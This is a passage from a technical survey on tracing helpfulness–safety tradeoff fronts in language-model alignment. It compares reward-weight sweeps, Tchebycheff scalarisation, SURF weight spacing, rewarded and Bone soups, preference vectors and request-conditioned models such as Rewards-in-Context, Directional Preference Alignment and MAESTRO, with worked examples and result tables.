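A limited network can also put dents in the attainable set. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies this in simple linear networks that share one layer between several prediction tasks. When the shared layer is too narrow to serve every task, some balanced solutions lie in dents that no weighting reaches. In one experiment, a network with a single shared unit predicted the torques of three robot arms. Across 100,000 random weightings, the solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well at the expense of the rest. Two methods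 that correct conflicting gradients found more balanced solutions.

Choosing at random between two networks fills in the dents. If the shared layer is wide enough, every task can reach its best training loss at once and the front shrinks to a single point, which means the whole tradeoff came from the network's limited capacity. The dents have been proved only for linear networks, and a language model trained only through a small adapter may or may not have a similar problem.

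### Alternatives to the weighted sum

Tchebycheff scalarisation can reach the dents directly. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best attainable value on each score, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls. In the deterministic example with equal weights, refusing and complying each fall short by 1 on one score, while the partial answer falls short by 0.6 on both, so this method selects the partial answer.

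*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) also gives this as the method's advantage over weighted sums. When Jiang and colleagues tested both on two artificial fronts that curve inwards, the weighted-sum sweep found only the two end points, while 16 Tchebycheff weights found 16 different points. However, taking the larger of two values makes the objective less smooth and harder to optimise.

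Developers can also set a threshold instead of a weight. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents an algorithm for language models that maximises one reward while keeping the others above chosen levels. A developer could ask for the most helpful model with an average safety score of at least 0.7, without guessing which weight produces that score. When the attainable set is convex, each threshold that some policy can exceed corresponds to some weight, so both methods trace the same front. The threshold is still easier to set, because it is in the same units as the score.

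### Reward scales and the number of runs

A weight of 0.5 gives the two goals equal influence only if their rewards vary by similar amounts. If the safety reward model in the example used a scale ten times as large, so that refusing scored 10 instead of 1, the two goals would have equal influence at a weight of about 0.91 on helpfulness. In a sweep from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, safety would then have more influence in ten of the eleven models.

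Adding a constant to a reward does not change the best policy, because the constant cancels in the formula for it. Multiplying both rewards by 2 has the same effect as halving β, so the scale of the rewards changes how far the models move from the reference model. A common remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation over the reference model's responses.

Lee and colleagues replaced the raw rewards with approximate ranks within each batch when choosing which balances between the rewards to train on, so that the reward with larger numbers would not dominate the choice. They still trained the policy on the raw weighted sum, so the balance a user requests depends on the rewards' original scales.

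A sweep also takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs and 101.94 GPU hours to trace one front for a model with 7 billion parameters. Training two specialists and averaging their weights took 18.53 GPU hours, and training the group's single conditioned model took 8.95. The number of runs in a sweep rises quickly with the number of goals. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings for two goals, 66 for three and 286 for four.

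Training a separate model for each weight takes more compute but doesn't guarantee a better front. For any given weight, no policy can score higher on the training objective than the exact optimum, but Lee and colleagues' conditioned model matched or beat the eleven separate models on both harmlessness and helpfulness. Either the separate models stopped short of their optimum, or the conditioned model moved further from the reference model.

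### Spacing the points evenly

Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced points. In the table, Base 1 moves by 0.17 between weights 0 and 0.25, by 0.49 in each of the next two steps, and by 0.17 in the last. The five models therefore form a close pair at each end of the curve, with only one model in the middle, where a developer is most likely to look for a compromise.

For a single prompt, Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the point moves as the weight changes. The speed depends mainly on the variance of the difference between the two rewards under the current policy, divided by β. When Base 1 splits its responses between refusing and complying, the variance is 0.86, and a small change in weight shifts many responses. At the ends of the sweep, where the model nearly always does the same thing, the variance is about 0.1. A lower β makes the changes more abrupt.

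Their method, SURF, corrects the spacing by choosing the weights according to distance along the curve:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model at each for a limited time.
2. Score the models and add up the straight-line distances between neighbours.
3. Draw a smooth curve through these totals to estimate what fraction of the front lies below each weight.
4. Read off the weights that would divide the front into equal lengths, and move the current weights part of the way towards them.
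5. Continue training each model from where it stopped, now at its new weight, and repeat.

Because the models continue training from their previous state, the method doesn't need a new set of full training runs each time the weights change. For Base 1, changing the weights from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to 0, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 1 makes all four gaps between neighbouring points nearly equal, at 0.32 to 0.33. The new points at (0.32, 0.77) and (0.78, 0.29) replace two near the ends of the curve.

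Deep Sea Treasure is a small grid game with a tradeoff between travel time and the value of the treasure found. Evenly spaced weights left long stretches of the front empty, and the largest gap between neighbouring points was 17 times as long as the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45 and, by filling the empty stretches, roughly doubled the hypervolume.

In a smaller test on language models, Jiang and colleagues trained adapters for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the original. Evenly spaced weights and SURF had the same training budget per weight.

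| | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |
| Variation in gap length (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Largest gap ÷ smallest gap | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |

The ranges are standard deviations over ten batches of 64 prompts. If the batches are independent, the difference in gap variation is about five standard errors, so SURF clearly improved the spacing of these models. The evidence for a gain in hypervolume is weaker, at a little under two standard errors. The ratio of largest to smallest gap is too noisy to add much. The ranges don't include variation between training runs. Summary quality and faithfulness are also an easy pair of goals, since Lee and colleagues found little tradeoff between them in their own tests.

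SURF is also sensitive to scale, because Jiang and colleagues measure distance without rescaling the scores. If one score varies ten times as much as the other, the distance between models depends almost entirely on that score. A developer can avoid this by putting the scores on comparable scales first. SURF also accepts target positions that aren't equally spaced, so a developer who has already ruled out the most cautious models can concentrate the training runs on the rest of the curve.

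## Tracing the curve by averaging model weights

Weight averaging needs only one training run per reward, however many points on the curve the developer wants, while a sweep over reward weights needs a new run for every point. The developer trains a specialist model for each reward, then averages the specialists' parameters, also called weights, to make the models in between. Rame and colleagues named the results rewarded soups, after model soups, an earlier technique that averages models fine-tuned for the same goal with different settings.

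### The procedure and its two hypotheses

For helpfulness and safety, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from one model that has already been through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tune one copy on the helpfulness reward alone, giving parameters θ₁, and another on the safety reward alone, giving θ₂. Use the same algorithm and settings for both.
3. Choose a coefficient λ between 0 and 1 and average every parameter: θ_λ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.
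4. Score the averaged model on both axes, using new prompts.
5. Slide λ from 0 to 1, for example in steps of 0.1, and plot the models in order.

Each mixture is an ordinary model of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run than a specialist. Using more rewards requires more specialists, with coefficients that add up to 1.

Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. Write R₁(θ) and R₂(θ) for the average helpfulness and safety rewards of the model with parameters θ. The first hypothesis is that, for both rewards and every λ,

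$$R_k(\lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2) \;\ge\; \lambda R_k(\theta_1) + (1-\lambda) R_k(\theta_2)$$

In words, a model that mixes the specialists' weights scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the specialists' scores, taken in the same proportions. Choosing between the specialists at random in those proportions would achieve that score on average, so there is no reason to use a mixed model that falls below it on both rewards.

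The second hypothesis is stronger. It holds that the mixtures form the whole front:

$$\{\,(R_1(\theta_\lambda),\, R_2(\theta_\lambda)) : 0 \le \lambda \le 1\,\} \;=\; \text{the Pareto front over } \Theta$$

Here Θ is the set of parameters that the same fine-tuning procedure could reach, so even this hypothesis is about a traced front, not the limits of the task.

Neither hypothesis is obvious, because a network's output depends on its parameters in a very non-linear way, and a point halfway between two good networks could easily be a bad one. When performance holds up along the straight path between two networks' parameters, this is called linear mode connectivity. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) notes that few cases are known, and in all the cases it lists, the models start from shared parameters and then differ in something like their random seed, settings, data or reward.

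### Why closeness makes averaging plausible

Close to its peak, a smooth function looks like an upside-down bowl. If fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, each reward is then roughly quadratic around its own specialist. In the simplest version, the bowl is equally steep in every direction:

$$R_k(\theta) = R_k(\theta_k) - \eta_k\,\lVert\theta - \theta_k\rVert^2$$

where η_k is the steepness. Both hypotheses follow from this formula. Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. The midpoint is half as far from each peak as the other specialist is, so it loses only a quarter as much and scores 0.75 on both rewards. Choosing a specialist at random would average 0.5.

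The formula also implies that the front lies on the line between the specialists. If a model is off that line, moving it to the nearest point between the specialists brings it closer to both peaks, which raises both rewards.

The best λ for a reward weight w is wη₁ / (wη₁ + (1 − w)η₂), which equals w only if the two rewards are equally steep. A λ of 0.5 therefore may not weight the two goals equally, and a developer who wants a particular balance should choose λ by scoring the mixtures on held-out data.

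Real rewards are steeper in some directions than in others. Some parameters may matter a lot for safety and hardly at all for helpfulness, and these would need a different λ from the rest. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss when the two bowls have the same axes and their steepness differs by at most a factor M along any axis. In the example above, with equal reward weights, their bound simplifies to

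$$\frac{(M-1)^2}{4(M+1)^2}$$

The best mixture still scores 0.75. The best possible model could score at most 0.03 more on average for M = 2, but up to 0.17 more for M = 10.

The closeness of the two networks also helps explain why averaging their weights can approximate the sweep. Rame and colleagues show that when two networks are close, the averaged network's output is roughly the average of their outputs, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between them. A language model's raw outputs are logits, the scores it converts into probabilities for the next token. Averaging logits amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, and the best policy at an intermediate reward weight is also a geometric mean of the two specialists' policies. The match is only approximate for long responses, because the model rescales its probabilities at every token.

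In the earlier three-response example with Base 1, the safety specialist gives the partial answer 7% of the time and the helpfulness specialist gives it 3% of the time. The equally weighted geometric mean of their distributions gives it 15% of the time, the same rate as in the sweep. Averaging can therefore make a good compromise more common than in either specialist.

Shared pre-training keeps the specialists close. Two networks trained separately from random starting points may do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so averaging them combines parameters with unrelated roles. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two reasons to expect averaging to work better for large language models. Their fine-tuned versions share a long training history, and they have many spare parameters. It adds that neither guarantees a safe merge. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) provide some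 direct evidence for the first reason in *Diffract*. They averaged models that had continued pre-training on different subjects, such as mathematics and general text, and the mixtures got better as the original pre-training got longer.

### Results against a full sweep

Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, after teaching it to follow instructions. They used PPO to train adapters for writing one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored how complete a summary was, and the other scored how faithful it was to the original. For two datasets, they also ran a full sweep over the reward weights.

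The paper measures hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point beyond it, so lower is better, not higher as is usual.

| Summaries of | Rewarded soup | Reward-weight sweep |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The sweep left about 7% less area uncovered than the soup on news, and the soup left about 1% less than the sweep on Reddit. The Reddit result is best read as a tie, since there is no measure of variation between training runs. Averaging the weights of two specialist models came close to matching a whole series of training runs.

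Summary rewards like these are an easy pair for averaging, though, and Rame and colleagues acknowledge that it does better when the rewards are similar. In image captioning, the soup was clearly ahead of the sweep for two similar measures of overlap with human captions, but the sweep was ahead when they replaced one of these with METEOR, which conflicted with the others. Averaging also did worse in image generation when they added a reward for detecting explicit images that was inversely related to image quality. Their two explanations are that opposed rewards push the specialists further apart and that they make the steepness ratio M larger.

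Averaging is least reliable for the pairs of behaviours with the sharpest tradeoffs, and its errors make those tradeoffs look worse than they are. This matters for helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict in the reward models that developers use.

Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and captions, and the averaged models still performed well. Their summaries also stayed fluent, as measured by how predictable the text was to two other language models.

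### Specialists trained on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a two-parameter example how the best compromise can lie off the line:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The specialists are at the two peaks, (1, 1) and (3, −1). Their midpoint, (2, 0), has an average reward of −3.5. The best point at equal reward weights is (2, −0.6), which has an average reward of −2.6. It is closer to the second peak because the second reward is four times as steep in y.

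Most of that gap comes from choosing the wrong λ. Moving λ to about 0.29 raises the average reward to −2.86, and the remaining gap of 0.26 comes from staying on the line. That remaining gap is a real loss, because the point that is optimal at a weight of 0.45 on the first reward scores higher than this mixture on both rewards.

Xie and colleagues reduce the gap between the averaged models and the front by training less specialised models. For two goals, each model's reward puts a share b on its main goal and 1 − b on the other. In the example, models trained with b = 0.6 land at (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Their midpoint is about (2, −0.58), which scores within 0.001 of the best average reward. The two models are already on the front and closer together than full specialists, so the straight line between them has less room to depart from the front.

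The mixing coefficients have to change too. If b = 0.7 and a user wants weight w on the first goal, the coefficient on the first model is (w − 0.3)/0.4. At w = 0.5 this gives an even mixture, and at w = 0.7 it gives the first model alone. At w = 1 the coefficient is 1.75, with −0.75 on the other model, so the method has to extrapolate to reach the ends of the front. When Xie and colleagues used w itself as the coefficient, the results were worse than an ordinary soup's on one of three pairs of goals and only slightly better on the other two.

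They chose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training with each value for a fifth of the usual steps. They used Llama 2 7B for the assistant and Reddit tasks and a smaller model, T5-large, for long-form question answering. A higher hypervolume is better.

| Pair of goals | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant: helpful, harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Assistant: helpful, humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
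| Reddit summaries: faithful, preferred | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Long answers: factual, relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Long answers: complete, relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Long answers: factual, complete | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Bone Soup was ahead on all six pairs. The largest gain was on summaries, where the two goals are probably the most compatible. When two goals are compatible, training a specialist on only one of them misses improvements on the other that would barely lower its score on the first. Training on mixed rewards recovers those improvements.

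Part of the improvement may come from a step after merging, in which Xie and colleagues pushed each model 10% to 50% further from the starting model, choosing the distance on validation data. Averaging tends to leave a model closer to the starting model than the specialists are. If two specialists have moved equally far in perpendicular directions, their midpoint has moved only 71% as far. Pushing it further can raise both rewards, but it will usually raise the KL divergence as well. A comparison at equal KL would separate this effect from the benefit of mixed rewards.

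### Adding and subtracting preferences

Another variation replaces the average with a sum. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train four models with DPO from the same starting point. One learns from helpfulness comparisons and one from harmlessness comparisons. The other two learn from the same comparisons with the labels swapped, so they become unhelpful and harmful. Subtracting the parameters of each bad model from those of its good counterpart gives two preference vectors, φ_helpful and φ_harmless. The developer then adds these to the starting model:

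$$\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + \eta_1\,\varphi_{\text{helpful}} + \eta_2\,\varphi_{\text{harmless}}$$

This method has two sliders instead of the one in a rewarded soup, so it covers a plane in parameter space. The developer can strengthen both goals at once, whereas raising one goal in a rewarded soup always lowers the share of the other. Liang and colleagues presented the method at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

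They set both sliders to 1 and compared it with a rewarded soup trained by PPO. The scores come from two existing reward models, and higher is better on both.

| Starting model | Soup: helpful, harmless | Preference vectors: helpful, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46, 4.76 | 1.39, 3.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.81, 5.57 | 2.00, 3.25 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.81, 2.90 | 1.34, 2.47 |

The preference-vector models were more helpful and less harmless than the soups every time, so neither method dominates. Human raters saw the same pattern, with the preference-vector model winning 77.5% of its helpfulness comparisons and 52.2% of its harmlessness comparisons, compared with 38.4% and 58.6% for the soup. Each method gives only one point per starting model, and two points at different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness can't show which method has the better front.

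The preference-vector model also refused fewer harmless questions, 10.1% compared with 18.9%, and took 4 hours to train instead of 31. Much of this advantage probably comes from DPO. Two other DPO methods in the same test, which don't merge models, produced models that refused about 6.5% and took an hour to train. A soup of DPO specialists would have been a cleaner comparison.

The two methods also change the model by different amounts. An even average applies half of each specialist's change. If training on swapped labels moves a model equally far in the opposite direction, a preference vector is twice the size of the original change. A slider setting of 1 would then apply four times as much of that change as the even average does. Answers to common-sense questions stayed accurate at moderate settings, and the best overall results came between 1 and 1.5.

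A new goal can be added without retraining the earlier vectors. Liang and colleagues made a third vector from preferences for emotionally supportive replies and added it to the 3B model. The score for emotional support rose from −1.9 to 6.5, but helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.04 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91, so the tradeoff remained.

### How averaging fails

An experiment in robot control shows what can happen without shared pre-training. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of policies to control a simulated running robot. One policy was trained to satisfy a teacher who gave speed a weight of 0.6 and energy saving 0.4, and the other to satisfy a teacher with the weights reversed. Both policies in a pair started from the same parameters, which had not been pre-trained. The table gives the average return, or total reward, by each teacher's standard.

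| Share of policy B | Teacher A's return | Teacher B's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Both returns fall by about two thirds towards the middle and then recover. Averaging the weights caused this drop. In a tradeoff, one return would rise as the other fell. The teachers' goals also overlapped heavily, and Adikari and colleagues' main method, which trains policies directly on different balances, found good compromises for the same task. A plot of only the undominated points would leave out the drop, because the 0.8 mixture dominates every other mixture in the table.

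Shared pre-training may not be enough for averaging to work if the specialists learn by different methods. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) used six training methods to train adapters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same set of worked mathematics solutions. They averaged the adapters' changes in pairs and measured the loss on the correct final answer. Most paths were smooth, but the path from RIFT, which weights each example by its reward, to DPO crossed what they describe as a sharp barrier, where the loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64. The same pattern appeared on a Llama model.

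The evidence for a barrier is weaker than it first appears. The loss of 8.64 belongs to the DPO model itself, which solved 93.5% of a standard set of school mathematics questions, the most of the six models. Its loss is high because the test requires the final answer straight after the question, while the DPO model normally writes out a long solution first. The quoted losses simply rise towards the DPO end, whereas a barrier would require mixtures that do worse than a random choice between the two models. The losses do show that behaviour changes abruptly in one part of the path, where small steps in λ would be hard to control. Letting each mixture write a full solution and counting the correct answers would settle whether there is a barrier.

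The same study also shows that specialists can average well even when their parameters differ greatly. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds changed the parameters in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, where 1 means identical. Yet the loss at their midpoint was only 0.004 higher. Nikolich and colleagues attribute the low similarity to the random starting values of the adapters. A developer therefore can't tell from the parameters alone whether averaging will work and has to test the mixtures.

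### Checking the path

The developer can run the first check without any training, by scoring mixtures at steps of about 0.1 and comparing each with the straight line between the specialists' scores. A dip below the line on both axes means that averaging has damaged the model. Testing only the midpoint could miss a narrow dip elsewhere, and testing only the ends would miss even the collapse in the robot experiment.

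But a path with no dips may still lie well inside the front. To check, the developer trains one model directly on the equally weighted reward, from the same starting point and with the same algorithm and β, and plots it alongside the mixtures. The developer should compare it with the whole curve, not just the λ = 0.5 mixture, because equal reward weights need not correspond to equal mixing weights. Rame and colleagues used this check for several tasks where a full sweep would have taken too much compute. In most cases the curve passed through or close to the directly trained model. For a simulated walking humanoid, the directly trained model was slightly better.

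Going by Lee and colleagues' measurements, training two specialists and the extra midpoint model would take a little over a quarter of the GPU hours of a full sweep. If the midpoint model lies well outside the curve, the developer can average it with each specialist in turn, replacing one long path with two shorter ones. Rame and colleagues suggest combining averaging with reward-weight training in this way when rewards are strongly opposed.

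If the curve passes both checks, moving along a single direction in parameter space trades one behaviour for the other about as efficiently as retraining does, at least near the midpoint. Better models may still exist off the line or beyond its ends. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), for example, extrapolated along the line through two specialist code-writing models and extended the front past both of them. In Rame and colleagues' captioning experiment, averaging the specialists' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but took twice the compute to run.

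The midpoint model can't rule out better models either, because it shares its starting point, algorithm and β with the specialists. In the Base 1 example, a perfect soup and a perfect midpoint model would match exactly, yet lowering β gives a model that beats them on both scores.

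## Tracing the curve with one model that accepts a requested balance

A single model can cover the whole curve if the desired balance is part of its input, an approach researchers call conditioning. The developer trains the model on many different balances, and users then move along the curve by changing the balance they request.

A user can request a balance by naming target scores, such as helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the model should produce an answer with those scores. The user can instead name priorities, such as 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, and the model should produce the best answer under that weighting.

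### Asking for target scores

Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed target scores in *SteerLM* (2023) as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which normally fixes the balance before anyone uses the model. A predictor model first learns from human ratings to label answers with attributes such as quality, helpfulness and toxicity. The developer uses it to label large collections of existing answers, then fine-tunes a language model to reproduce each answer from the prompt and the labels. Optionally, the model then generates new answers and trains on those too. In *HelpSteer* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter predictor supplied nine labels for training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

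Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, replaced the attribute labels with scores from reward models. For two goals, their method runs as follows:

1. Score every answer in the dataset with both reward models, rescale each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and write the two scores after the prompt.
2. Fine-tune the model to reproduce each answer from the prompt and its scores. Poor answers are useful here, because their labels mark them as poor.
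3. Ask the model for answers near the front by setting one reward to its maximum and the other to a random value. Score the results, discard answers that fall below the 70th percentile on both rewards, and fine-tune on the rest together with the best of the original data.
4. When a user supplies weights, convert them into target scores and write those after the prompt.

The third step is included because few answers in the original data score well on both rewards. In the fourth step, a goal with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest reward in the training data as its target. For a smaller weight w, the target is a fraction 2w of the way from the lowest reward to the highest. Weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness therefore become a request for the maximum helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward 60% of the way up its range.

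Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. Their front lay outside the fronts from a rewarded soup and a five-point sweep over reward weights. Tracing it took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for the soup and 1,477 for the sweep.

Rewards-in-Context had an even clearer lead on summaries, which the paper attributes to the model each method started from. The base model already wrote faithful summaries, but supervised fine-tuning made it less faithful. The sweep and the soup both started from the fine-tuned model and never fully regained the lost faithfulness, while Rewards-in-Context started from the base model. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent conflict between faithfulness and human preference came from starting with the fine-tuned model.

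The results on assistants have not held up as well. When Lee and colleagues ran the method on BeaverTails over five seeds, its hypervolume was 6.60, compared with 8.79 for rewarded soups. Its front also fell far inside the others when scored by reward models that weren't used in training. The method no longer saved compute either, taking 20.1 GPU hours against 18.5 for the soup. There was much less to save because a single reinforcement learning run took Lee and colleagues about 9 GPU hours, compared with about 300 for Yang and colleagues.

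### When no answer has the requested scores

A more basic fault of target scores is that users can request combinations that no response can achieve. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. A very short summary of the play may not be able to score 10 for helpfulness. If so, the training data contain no example of what the user asked for, and the model's behaviour is hard to predict.

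In the earlier three-response example, suppose the training data come from Base 1, which gives the partial answer only 5% of the time. A perfectly trained model given target scores of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety would always give the partial answer, because every training example with those labels is a partial answer. The weighted-sum sweep came close to this only when β was near zero. But no training example is labelled 1 for both, so if a user requests those scores, the result depends on how the network extrapolates.

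Targets can also be too low. If a prompt has an answer that scores well on both goals, requesting middling scores on both directs the model away from it. Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests that setting targets too low is worse on average than setting them too high. When the goals are weighted equally, their usual conversion sets both targets to the maximum reward, which is often unattainable when the goals conflict. An alternative that sets each target at about 71% of its range produced a very similar front, while a linear conversion that sets each at 50% did worse. Setting the targets too high therefore seems to do limited harm to average scores, though averages can hide bad answers to individual prompts.

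Even when the target is attainable, the original training method doesn't check whether the model hits it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points this out and describes a revised version, SteerLM 2.0, which trains the model towards the distribution

$$P(y \mid a, x) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, y)$$

where a is the set of requested attributes and the last factor is the probability that answer y has them. Like the exact formula for the best policy, this multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor. For an unattainable request, that factor is tiny for every answer, so small errors in the predictor decide which one the model favours.

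Neither version of SteerLM's supervised training includes the usual KL penalty. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a modified version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and its text became very hard to predict, while the DPO model stayed much closer.

### Asking for priorities

A request for priorities always has a best answer, because some available response must have the highest weighted score. Wang and colleagues built their method, Directional Preference Alignment, around this. The user gives a direction v = (v₁, v₂) of length 1, and the model should maximise

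$$R = v_1 \times \text{helpfulness} + v_2 \times \text{verbosity}$$

Suppose one summary scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 62 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness chooses the weights (1, 0) and gets the longer summary. With (0.8, −0.6), the longer one has a weighted total of 20 and the shorter one 25.6, so the user gets the shorter one. The user doesn't need to know in advance how helpful a short summary of this play can be.

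The experiment, from early 2024, used the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. For labelling, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict human and GPT-4 ratings, including one for verbosity. The training procedure was then:

1. For each prompt, draw five directions between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), so that verbosity counts for nothing or against the answer.
2. Generate 16 answers for each direction and keep the one with the highest R.
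3. Fine-tune on the selected answers, with the direction written into the system prompt.
4. Use the new model to generate answers for the next round, and repeat for four rounds.

To request a different balance at inference, the user only has to change the numbers in the system prompt. An ordinary fine-tuned model couldn't follow them at the start, so Wang and colleagues used a SteerLM model to generate the first round of answers.

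On 2,000 validation prompts, the new model's front dominated those of SteerLM and a DPO model built from the same starting point, and it moved further out with every round. However, the scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers, the method beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that fitting their reward model closely didn't guarantee better answers by GPT-4's standards.

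The comparison with SteerLM also changes several things at once. At each verbosity level, SteerLM's target was the highest helpfulness that any answer in the dataset had reached, which was probably unattainable for many prompts. SteerLM also didn't get the other method's four rounds of choosing the best of 16 answers. The experiment shows that priorities can give smooth control over length but can't show how much of the improvement came from replacing target scores.

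A user's request can change the model's parameters instead of appearing in the prompt. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) described a general framework in which the requested weights can determine how several learned sets of parameters combine. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method from 2024, Panacea, which writes the requested weights into an adapter. An adapter changes each of the model's weight matrices by adding a few simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. Panacea learns the patterns but sets some of the strengths according to the user's priorities.

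### Choosing which balances to train on

The developer has to decide how often each balance comes up during training. Panacea draws balances evenly, except that it draws single-goal requests more often. Other methods use a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that add up to 1. For two goals, parameters of (5, 5) concentrate the draws around equal weights, and only about 0.2% give either goal a weight below 0.1, compared with about 41% for parameters of (0.5, 0.5).

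In Lee and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, the sampling setting (5, 5) worked for harmlessness against helpfulness but failed for humour against helpfulness. A developer who tuned the sampling on one pair of goals and reused it on the other would get a poor front and might wrongly attribute it to a conflict between the goals.

Optimising the average over all balances can hide this. Suppose a difficult group of balances makes up 10% of the draws. If a change to the model raises the weighted score by 1 point for the other 90% and lowers it by 1 point for the difficult group, the average rises by 0.8 points, so training favours the change.

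Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, published in October 2026, adjusts the sampling while the model trains:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[J_w(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

Here J_w is the policy's average weighted reward when the request is w, θ is the model's parameters, and α is the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution. In each training step, the algorithm first generates a small batch of answers for balances drawn from the current distribution and adjusts α to favour the balances with the lowest weighted scores. It then draws new balances from the adjusted distribution and runs an ordinary PPO update. The request is a plain sentence at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each goal.

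The table gives results on BeaverTails, averaged over five seeds. The worst balance is the lowest weighted score among the requests tested.

| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Worst balance | Humorous–helpful: hypervolume | Worst balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| Rewarded soup | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
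| Bone Soup | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |

The adaptive sampling probably explains only part of this lead. In the separate test on HH-RLHF, MAESTRO beat a conditioned model with the best fixed sampling by a modest margin when trading harmlessness against helpfulness, and by a much larger margin when trading humour against helpfulness.

A balance can have a low weighted score even when more training wouldn't raise it. In the three-response example, the best possible weighted score is 1 when only one goal counts, 0.8 at equal weights and 0.75 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.75. Even if the policy already achieved these scores, MAESTRO's rule would keep shifting the sampling towards the last balance. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible score would avoid this, but the developer would need to know that best score.

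The model learns something general about following requests. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of goals, then gave it requests for the other pair. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained starting model's scores with the same prompts.

With one pair of summary scores, MAESTRO gave nearly the same answer whatever the requested balance. A full sweep, with a separately trained model at each weight, also spread out only slightly, so there was little tradeoff to trace, and MAESTRO's result does not show a failure of control.

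The same β may also restrain a conditioned model more than a specialist. When two goals are requested equally often, each reward has an average weight of only one half on behaviour that doesn't depend on the request, while a specialist's reward has full weight and the KL penalty is the same for both. Lee and colleagues therefore tried halving β and got better fronts, though they also doubled the target KL in those runs. Matching β is not enough to make a fair comparison between a conditioned model and a set of specialists.

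### LambdaMix: one adapter per goal

LambdaMix followed in November 2026. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give the model one adapter for each goal and let the requested weights decide how much of each to use. For two goals with weights λ₁ and λ₂, each adapted layer has the weight matrix

$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\left(\lambda_1 B_1 A_1 + \lambda_2 B_2 A_2\right)$$

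where W₀ is the frozen original, each product B·A is one adapter's change, and α/r is a fixed scale (this α has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameters). A soup of two specialist adapters has the same form. The difference is in the training. Specialists train alone and meet only when someone averages them, while LambdaMix's adapters train inside the mixtures that users will later request.

One update works like this:

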